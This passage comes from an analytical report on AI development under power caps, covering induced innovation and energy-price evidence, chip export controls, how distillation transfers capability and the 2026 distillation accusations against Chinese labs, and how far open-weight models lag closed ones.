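The same openness also helps the leaders. Like Heim and Huang, Amodei expected US companies to use DeepSeek's methods in much larger training runs. Epoch AI agrees that leaders and followers copy each other, especially when a follower publishes its models. Outsiders can see that K3 uses DeepSeek's attention design because Moonshot published the configuration, but they cannot check whether Claude or GPT uses it. People relying on public information can therefore easily overestimate how much published methods help followers relative to leaders.

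None of these releases shows a small actor matching the frontier by itself. DeepSeek may have had tens of thousands of chips, and R1 came after OpenAI had demonstrated that reasoning models worked. Moonshot itself reported that K3, even with 2.8 trillion parameters, trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Epoch AI concludes that better methods, copying and distillation together probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it does not rule this out.

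## Does scarce electricity make laboratories find efficiency gains faster?

In the earlier example, the cap brought followers a capability sooner only if it made efficiency improve faster (case C). Economists use the term "induced innovation" for the mechanism that might cause this. John Hicks proposed it in 1932, writing that when one input becomes expensive relative to the others, the change is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that uses less of that input (quoted in Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999, *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*).

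Scarcity does not always attract inventors, though. Economist Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* describes two forces that determine when it does. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce inputs, because savings on them are worth more. The market size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because an invention that works with an abundant input has more uses.

The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the simplest version of the theory, halving the supply of an input multiplies the relative productivity of the technologies that use it by 2^(1−σ). Their relative productivity therefore rises by 41% if σ is 0.5 and falls by half if σ is 2. Chips cannot run without power, so σ for chips and electricity is probably low, and the theory predicts that a shortage of power would steer invention towards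 saving it.

### Energy prices and invention

Newell and colleagues tested Hicks's idea on household appliances, using data on 1,425 models of air conditioner and gas water heater, mostly from Sears catalogues published between 1958 and 1993. They estimated how efficient the models on sale would have been if energy prices had stayed at their low 1973 level. By 1993, relative to the manufacturers' other inputs, electricity had become 24% more expensive and gas 69% more expensive.

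| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average efficiency from 1973 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | not estimated | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

(The figures run to 1993, or 1988 for central air conditioners. The effects interact, so the shares do not add up to 100%.)

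Energy prices therefore explain between a quarter and a half of the improvement. Part of that share came from manufacturers choosing to sell the more efficient of the models they already knew how to make, rather than from invention. Newell and colleagues found no sign that prices changed the overall rate of innovation, and prices changed its direction only for air conditioners.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) covers American patents from 1970 to 1994. Solar energy patent applications rose quickly after the 1973 oil crisis, from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), a later review of his results, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy technology's share of all patents by about 3.5%, and a doubling raises it by 28%. More than half of the effect occurs within five years.

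The effect of high energy prices on patenting also fades. Prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes the early decline to diminishing returns, since later energy patents were less useful to the inventors who followed.

Popp measured a share of patents, so his result, like the one for appliances, is about where inventors direct their effort, not how much they invent in total. AI developers already work hard to save compute because chips are expensive, so they may not have much effort left to redirect toward efficiency.

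### A small bill and a large shadow price

Electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Energy made up 2–6% of that cost, research staff 29–49% and computing hardware 47–64%. Across a larger set of frontier models, energy averaged 9% of the cost of the final training run, excluding staff.

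Newer data suggest that electricity makes up a similar share of costs. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 1 GW site with recent Nvidia servers costs a total of $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing hardware. If we assume that the hardware runs all year, that cooling and other overheads add 20% to its electricity use, and that electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.74 million, or 9% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to respond to a 100-word message, which would cost about 0.004 cents at that price.

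Doubling the price of electricity would therefore make compute only about 9% more expensive. If AI researchers responded to the cost of compute as inventors responded to energy prices in Popp's data, they would put about 3% more effort into saving compute.

A hard cap can have a much larger effect, because the operator cannot buy another megawatt at any price. Cottier and colleagues similarly warn that a small energy bill does not rule out power as a bottleneck. Under a cap, the relevant measure is the shadow price of power, which is the most the operator would pay for one more megawatt.

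Suppose the compute from that megawatt were worth $12 million a year. Everything except electricity costs $7.76 million, so the operator would be willing to pay up to $4.24 million for electricity with a market price of $0.74 million, or 40 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7.

But a nearly sixfold rise in the value of power does not make all efficiency research six times as valuable. The table compares the value per megawatt of two kinds of improvement.

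| A 10% improvement in | No cap ($ million a year) | Cap ($ million a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (useful work per operation) | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Chips (operations per joule) | 0.07 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

Without a cap, the operator keeps building until another megawatt is worth the $8.5 million it costs, so getting 10% more useful work from a megawatt is worth $0.85 million. With the cap, a megawatt is worth $12 million, so the same gain is worth $1.2 million. Better algorithms were already valuable before power ran short because they save chips as well as power. The chip improvement only lets the operator fit 10% more hardware into the same megawatt, and the operator still has to buy that hardware, so without a cap it saves little more than the electricity.

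Popp's elasticity implies that the cap would raise effort on algorithms by 13% and effort on energy-saving chips by 86%. These figures are illustrative, but the difference would remain under most changes to the assumptions. A shortage of power mainly rewards saving power, and chips that do more per watt help only those who can afford them.

### What companies would work on

Much of the potential saving does not depend on AI research. Epoch AI finds that graphics processors use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If an operator cut the other 60% by a quarter, the site could run 18% more processors on the same power. This would be worth billions of dollars to the owner of a gigawatt site but almost nothing to a university.

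The form of a limit also affects what people invent. Popp describes a rule that required American coal plants to install equipment that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because the plants gained nothing by exceeding 90%. After a 1990 law let plants trade permits to pollute, inventors patented fewer improvements, but the new ones did raise removal rates. A cap on the size of each site could similarly lead engineers to work on splitting training runs across several smaller sites, which gets around the limit without saving any compute.

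Companies already advertise power savings, but it is hard to tell how much of these savings is due to scarcity. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. Nearly everything that cuts the energy per prompt also cuts the chip time per prompt, so Google had good reason to make these improvements even without a power shortage.

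Chips offer a cleaner test, since a power shortage should affect their efficiency first. Nvidia already markets its chips by their output under a fixed power budget, but several years of concern about power have not visibly sped up the 40% annual gain in operations per joule. However, chips take years to design, and no frontier developer has yet faced a hard cap on power.

### Chip export controls as a test

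The nearest thing to an experiment on scarcity in AI began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that the hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But a chip company may do more research because its foreign competitors have left the market, and the study provides little evidence about whether AI developers learned to use less compute.

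One of DeepSeek's methods fits Hicks's idea well. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules. The method, described in the last section, exchanges data between chips while they compute, which reduces the time lost to slow links. But this is a single case, and developers with faster links use similar methods.

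In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a response to the controls across the whole field. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for work on six topics, including model compression, more efficient inference and training with less compute. They compared the number of Chinese and American contributions in each quarter with the number in the last quarter before the controls. China's output on these topics rose relative to America's.

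This comparison uses counts of papers, not shares, so it also reflects the overall growth of Chinese AI research. Suppose each country produces 1,000 AI papers a quarter, a tenth of them on efficiency. If China's total then doubles and America's grows by half, China will produce 50 more efficiency papers a quarter than the United States, although neither country has changed its priorities. Popp used shares to avoid this problem.

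The timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and researchers everywhere turned to language models and to ways of running them cheaply. The data include only two quarters before the baseline, too few to show whether China's share of this work was already growing.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They inferred each developer's country from the time of day the copy was made. If the times are in UTC, which GitHub uses, a developer in Berlin who copied a project in the early afternoon would have counted as Chinese.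 Copying a project also shows interest in using open models, which is different from discovering how to train them with less compute. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, not as effects of the controls.

Nobody outside China knows how scarce compute became there. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that companies stockpiled chips and found ways to use cloud services. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, especially any with smuggled chips. Its data cover only 10–20% of China's estimated computing performance. Without knowing how much compute a developer had, outsiders cannot tell how much a shortage contributed to its methods.

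There is no good comparison group either, because developers with plenty of chips also made rapid efficiency gains. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. They also mention vLLM, free software that lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who faced no export controls, developed it.

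Even a clear result would be hard to apply to a power cap, because the controls restricted followers, who could read the leaders' papers and learn from their models. A cap on the largest sites would instead restrict the leaders, who would have to find most of the savings themselves.

### When savings lead to more use

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Something similar may be happening with computing. In International Energy Agency estimates shown by Our World in Data, data centres' electricity use rose from about 270 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 485 in 2025, while the energy needed per task fell steeply. Kim, Prasad and Wagner (*Powering Data*, 2026) think that better chips, cooling and models can cut data centres' energy use 10- to 40-fold,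 but probably won't fully offset the growth in demand.

AI also became more useful over the same years, so rising use does not prove that efficiency caused it. The Jevons effect requires elastic demand, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of computing raises its use by more than 1%. Total spending then rises as the price falls.

Although a cap prevents electricity use from rising, the elasticity of demand still determines whether the cap strengthens the incentive to improve algorithms. A 10% improvement is worth about 10% of the value of all the compute a company runs. A cap makes each megawatt more valuable but leaves the company with fewer of them. If demand is elastic, the loss in quantity outweighs the rise in value. This is the market size effect again, and it makes a better algorithm worth less to the company than it would have been without the cap.

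The record for power at one site has been doubling every ten months. A company that kept this pace would have 2.3 times as many megawatts after a year. A capped company would then gain as much from a better algorithm only if its megawatts were worth 2.3 times their cost. In the shadow price example they are worth 1.4 times their cost, so the capped company's incentive falls behind the growing company's after about five months. For energy-saving chips, where the cap raises the payoff per megawatt 5.8-fold, this takes about two years.

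The value of a megawatt would probably keep rising as demand grew, which would delay both dates. A company in a close race might also value better models far beyond the revenue they bring in. A company that cannot build new sites can also spend the money on other things. The $30 billion cost of a gigawatt site would pay about 90,000 researchers for a year at $330,000 each, the median pay estimated by Cottier and colleagues. Far fewer experienced AI researchers are available to hire, so some of the extra money would go into higher salaries.

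### Experiments need power too

A power cap also limits the experiments researchers run to find efficiency gains. Barnett found that many past innovations needed little compute. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries much, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for the research. If he is right, the controls did little to hold back Chinese research, so they provide little evidence about what happens when research compute runs short. Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, assume that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows.

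The table shows how much more effort a capped laboratory would need to do research as fast as it would have without the cap. It assumes that experiments get a fixed share of the site's compute, which is 43% of its uncapped level after one year and 8% after three years.

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut in experimental compute | Effort needed after 1 year | Effort needed after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
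| 21% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 68% | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |

In Popp's data, a doubling of energy prices raised effort 1.28-fold, and the full response took well over five years. A response of that size would be enough for the first year in the top two rows, but by the third year it would fall just short even in the top row. Meeting the requirement in the table would only preserve the original pace. If the growth rate of efficiency rises in proportion to effort, the laboratory would need at least 26% more effort on top of that to go from threefold to fourfold annual gains, as in case C.

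A laboratory can protect its experiments for a while. Doubling their share of the site would make up for about ten months of lost growth, but it would leave less for training runs or paying customers. The laboratory could also run smaller experiments, but those would miss methods that help only in large runs.

A cap is therefore most likely to speed up the search for better algorithms in its first year or two, while a laboratory still has nearly as much compute for experiments as it would have had without one. Even then, the search would speed up only if researchers responded much faster than inventors did in the 1970s and small experiments remained a good guide to large ones. After that, the shortage of experimental compute grows every year, and extra effort yields less and less. Followers would benefit from early discoveries only once they learned of the new methods, and by then the leaders'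 research might already be slowing down.

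## How much capability spreads through distillation?

Distillation can let a follower gain from a leader's research without knowing the leader's methods. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. This can pass on a capability faster than published research does, but only after someone has built the teacher and let others use it.

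### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The original form of distillation, from 2015, trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next. If the text says "She poured the coffee into a cup", the student learns to give "cup" more probability and "mug" less, even though "mug" would have fit nearly as well. If the teacher gives "cup" 60% and "mug" 30%, the student learns that both are good answers.

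Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, use the standard distillation loss, which averages the following quantity over every position in the text:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there is only one other possible token, which the teacher gives the remaining 10%. If the student gives the three tokens 30%, 10% and 60%, the loss is

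0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.57

Developers usually mix this with the ordinary loss on real text:

L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_KL

The student follows the teacher more closely as α rises from 0 to 1. Lu and Liu generally got worse results when the student learned only from the teacher (α = 1) than when it learned partly from the teacher.

A simpler method is to train the student on text the teacher writes, as if it were any other text. With enough text, this has the same result. The student's average loss on the teacher's text equals KL(q ‖ p) plus the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. But each position in the text shows only one token sampled from those probabilities, so the student would need many completions of the coffee sentence to learn that "mug" comes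 up half as often as "cup".

The text can also include the teacher's reasoning trace (the steps it writes before its answer), which shows the student how to work through a problem.

| Method | With open weights or one's own model | As a customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Yes | No |
| Training on text | Yes | Yes |
| Training on reasoning traces | Yes | Limited, because providers hide or summarise them |

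Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the research institute Ai2, explains in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of a closed model can't match its probabilities because the service doesn't reveal enough of them. Training on the model's text is technically easy, but the leading providers' terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all three methods on it.

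Developers also use strong models to help train a student model without having it imitate them. The strong models clean up existing data, write practice problems and grade the student's answers. Lambert considers most of this work benign. People often call it distillation too, which makes it hard to say how much distillation any company does.

### What students gain

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to reason like R1. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (mostly easier mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science):

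| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much the smallest student seems to have learned depends on the test. It scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The smallest student has only about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing on that test, while the largest has four fifths.

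The training itself was cheap. At about 5,000 tokens each, the examples come to 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

or about a five-thousandth of R1's estimated training compute. Eight H100s running at a third of their peak 16-bit rate would finish in three or four days, which many university laboratories could afford. But Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the student, and DeepSeek had paid to build the teacher. A small team can do the last step cheaply only if others have supplied both models.

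Epoch AI finds that distilling R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It distrusts such a large difference between two tests and also looks at broader evidence. Olmo 3, Ai2's open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, but people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

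The savings seem to be much smaller in pretraining. Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The best teacher on each measure raised benchmark scores by 4.3% and cut perplexity (the student's uncertainty about the next token) by 4.3% on familiar kinds of text and 8.9% on others. Their models of the same size trained without a teacher needed roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text to match these gains. The real saving is smaller because the developer also has to run the teacher.

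The strongest teacher often did not improve the student most. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised its benchmark scores by 4.3%, while one nearly five times larger raised them by 2.8%. Even a teacher less than half the student's size, trained on less text, raised them by 1.3%. Similarly, Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that teams publishing reasoning data have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. A follower that loses access to a leader's newest model might therefore lose less than the gap between that model and the next best suggests.

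### Why a student still needs its own compute

Distillation now usually comes early in post-training, before reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that in mathematics tests, reinforcement learning usually improved a model more than distillation did. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best in these tests.

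A follower can't copy the reinforcement learning stage in the same way. The student model has to make its own attempts at each task, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the compute. The follower therefore needs chips and software environments where the model can practise. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important since developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and he expects this trend to continue. Distillation should remain most useful when a follower enters a field where it has little data of its own. His example is a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

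This also limits a follower's chances of overtaking a leader. Epoch AI counts distillation as a way to catch up, but thinks a follower can pass the frontier only by developing new methods of its own. Lambert notes that student models do sometimes outperform their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic also had its own research and compute to improve on what Sonnet learned. A follower would need a similar advantage to overtake a leader, since the leader's outputs show only what the leader's model can already do.

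Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, fears that China is planning to save money through distillation and then use it to leap ahead of the United States. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the spending. That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving, more than Epoch AI thinks distillation can provide in compute, though copying can also save research costs. Chinese developers would also have to turn the savings into computing power, and they are short of chips.

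### The accusations

Soon after R1 appeared in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues recount that R1's developers rebutted the allegations that year, but the allegations returned in 2026 with more detail. In a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* relays Google's report of a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

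Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) makes the most specific claims. The company says that three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools |
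| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewriting answers on politically sensitive topics |

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through technical records, some of which matched particular employees. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

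The US government then made similar accusations. An April memorandum from the White House science office described foreign campaigns to extract American models' capabilities. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory about the copying of American models. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and says that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

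China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected such claims in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said that there was no real evidence, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that after the September advisory, the ministry repeated that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Critics of the American companies can also point to a double standard, since writers, artists and news organisations are suing those companies for training on their work without permission.

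### Did the copying matter?

The number of exchanges is evidence that companies tried to learn from Claude, but not of how much they gained. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, because Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training. The data would also be cheap, since 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million at $15 per million, Moonshot's launch price for K3 output.

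DeepSeek's alleged share is much smaller. Its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples used to train the Qwen students, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He suspects a small team was running an experiment. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own model, so DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere.

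Some of the advisory's details do not fit the release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after both. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Lambert thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. China's argument about short intervals is somewhat persuasive here, but it does not rule out copying from older models, which the advisory also alleges.

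Outsiders can also find a few signs of distillation in models' outputs. Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, though Epoch is unsure how much weight to give it. Such signs can show that one model's text ended up in another's training data, but not how much the second model improved as a result.

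In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that data from frontier models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason. He denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress, and doubts that losing it would hold the Chinese laboratories back much. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) gives distillation more credit and writes that it probably explains a large part of how open models have kept up so far. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends on American models "in significant part", which is close to Lambert's view of the past and a much weaker claim than the agencies' "core".

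Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the accusations, have an interest in the answer because they compete with these companies. Anthropic also uses the distillation campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese developers look efficient partly because they copy, so their success does not show that controls fail. That reasoning holds even if distillation made them only several times more efficient. The stronger claim, that they could not have built such models without distillation, conflicts with what DeepSeek and Moonshot have published about their methods, much of which outsiders have checked or reused.

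### Defences and laws

Any defence against distillation makes a model less useful to honest customers. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Distillation Game* that the explanations and worked steps that make a model useful also make it easier to imitate. Providers already hide or shorten their models' reasoning for this reason. In the paper's experiments, student models given only summaries of commercial models' reasoning still gained some ability, and Allouah and colleagues conclude that distillation remains difficult to stop.

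OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about suspected campaigns, and the three agencies recommend slightly altering the responses sent to suspects. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic went further with new safeguards that it says cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, with fewer than one false alarm in a thousand (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It admits to losing revenue and inconveniencing some legitimate users. Anthropic applies one of these safeguards to all developer accounts on its newest models, but only to recently opened accounts on several older ones.

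If the claim is accurate, Chinese models that depend on Claude should start to fall behind over the next year, particularly in coding and agents. How far they fall behind will be an imperfect test of how much distillation matters, because the developers may still have data they collected earlier and can distill from other models.

US law has moved more slowly. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says existing computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably too weak against large, state-backed campaigns. The bill it discusses, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify foreign companies that improperly extract American models' capabilities, publish a list of them and consider sanctions. A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*).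 In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

Harrigan and a Democratic colleague proposed a milder bill in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary sharing among open-model developers. The Center for Data Innovation similarly wants Congress to narrow the Theft Act to protect legitimate research.

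Zhou reports that as of October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. A Senate proposal for the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models, along with models distilled from them. That would reduce demand for the copies but would not stop anyone from making them. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other measures to the bill, all aimed at China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Lambert expects limits on chips to be far more effective than limits on distillation, because physical goods are easier to control than access to an online service.

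These measures matter less once a follower has learned from a closed model and published its own weights, because other developers can then distil the follower's model by any of the three methods, without dealing with the original leader.

### What a power cap changes

Under a power cap, a leading company's users and researchers compete for the same electricity, so distillation becomes more valuable to the company. Leading companies already distil their large models into smaller ones for customers. If the small model needs a quarter of the operations per token, the company can serve four times as many tokens with the same power. The company can also train the small model to match the large model's output probabilities, which outside imitators cannot do.

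A cap could also leave followers less to copy, if leaders rationed their best models or kept them for internal use. Shutting out imitators would save too little power to be a reason by itself. For a model with 104 billion active parameters, the same as K3, producing 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is less than 1% of K3's estimated pretraining compute. A leader would be more likely to restrict access because paying customers already used all its capacity, or because its model had become a larger part of its advantage.

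Followers could still learn from the smaller models that leaders continued to sell, and the results on weaker teachers suggest that these would be good enough for many purposes. But followers could not copy a skill that only the withheld model had. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that delayed or restricted releases would be a temporary setback for Chinese developers. It argues that independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

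Even if leaders restricted nothing, a cap would delay the teacher. Whether this delays the follower depends on the follower's own compute. In the earlier example, the frontier developer reaches a capability after 1.0 years without a cap and 1.7 years with one, and the follower starts with a tenth of its compute. Suppose that distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a quarter, but that the follower can finish its copy no sooner than six months after the frontier developer gets there. If algorithms improve threefold a year in every case, the follower reaches the capability after this many years:

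| Annual growth in follower's compute | Without distillation | With distillation, no cap | With distillation, cap on leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.4-fold | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2-fold | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 4-fold | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In the top two rows, the follower is short of compute. The teacher is ready long before the follower can use it, so the cap makes no difference. In the third row, the follower has enough compute after 1.9 years but must wait about four months for the teacher. In the last row, the capped leader is so slow that the follower does better to train the model itself, and gets the capability five months later than it would have by copying an uncapped leader.

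Distillation therefore gives followers the capability sooner in most of these cases, but the cap never makes them get it any sooner. The cap delays followers whose compute is growing fast, and they are also the most likely to build strong open-weight models. Smaller actors who rely on those models would have to wait as well.

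## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Most measurements put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Researchers calculate the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a test. The result depends on the test, what counts as a match, and which dates they compare, so published lags for a single model can differ by a factor of three.

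### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score to the day its weights became public. The scores come from an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days after the release, no open-weight model had beaten that score, so the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The closed record had risen to 368 by then.

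The lag at launch is therefore the shortest that users of open weights experience. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If a new leader arrived every four months, always 64 days behind at launch, the lag would climb from 64 to about 186 days each time and average about 125. A two-month lag at launch is thus consistent with a four-month average lag for the same models.

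Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of comparisons on resampled data. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

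Such rules can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5, which it had beaten, but five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had nearly matched.

The four-month figure also understates the gap in performance. The average gap in score was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

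### The published estimates

Some publishers of these estimates have a stake in the answer. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report on them as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) was written for SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that sells research on the AI industry. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, published its first comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI gives newer results in *Open-weight models*, and The Decoder reports on Lyptus Research's study of hacking ability.

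| Measured by | Test | Period | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
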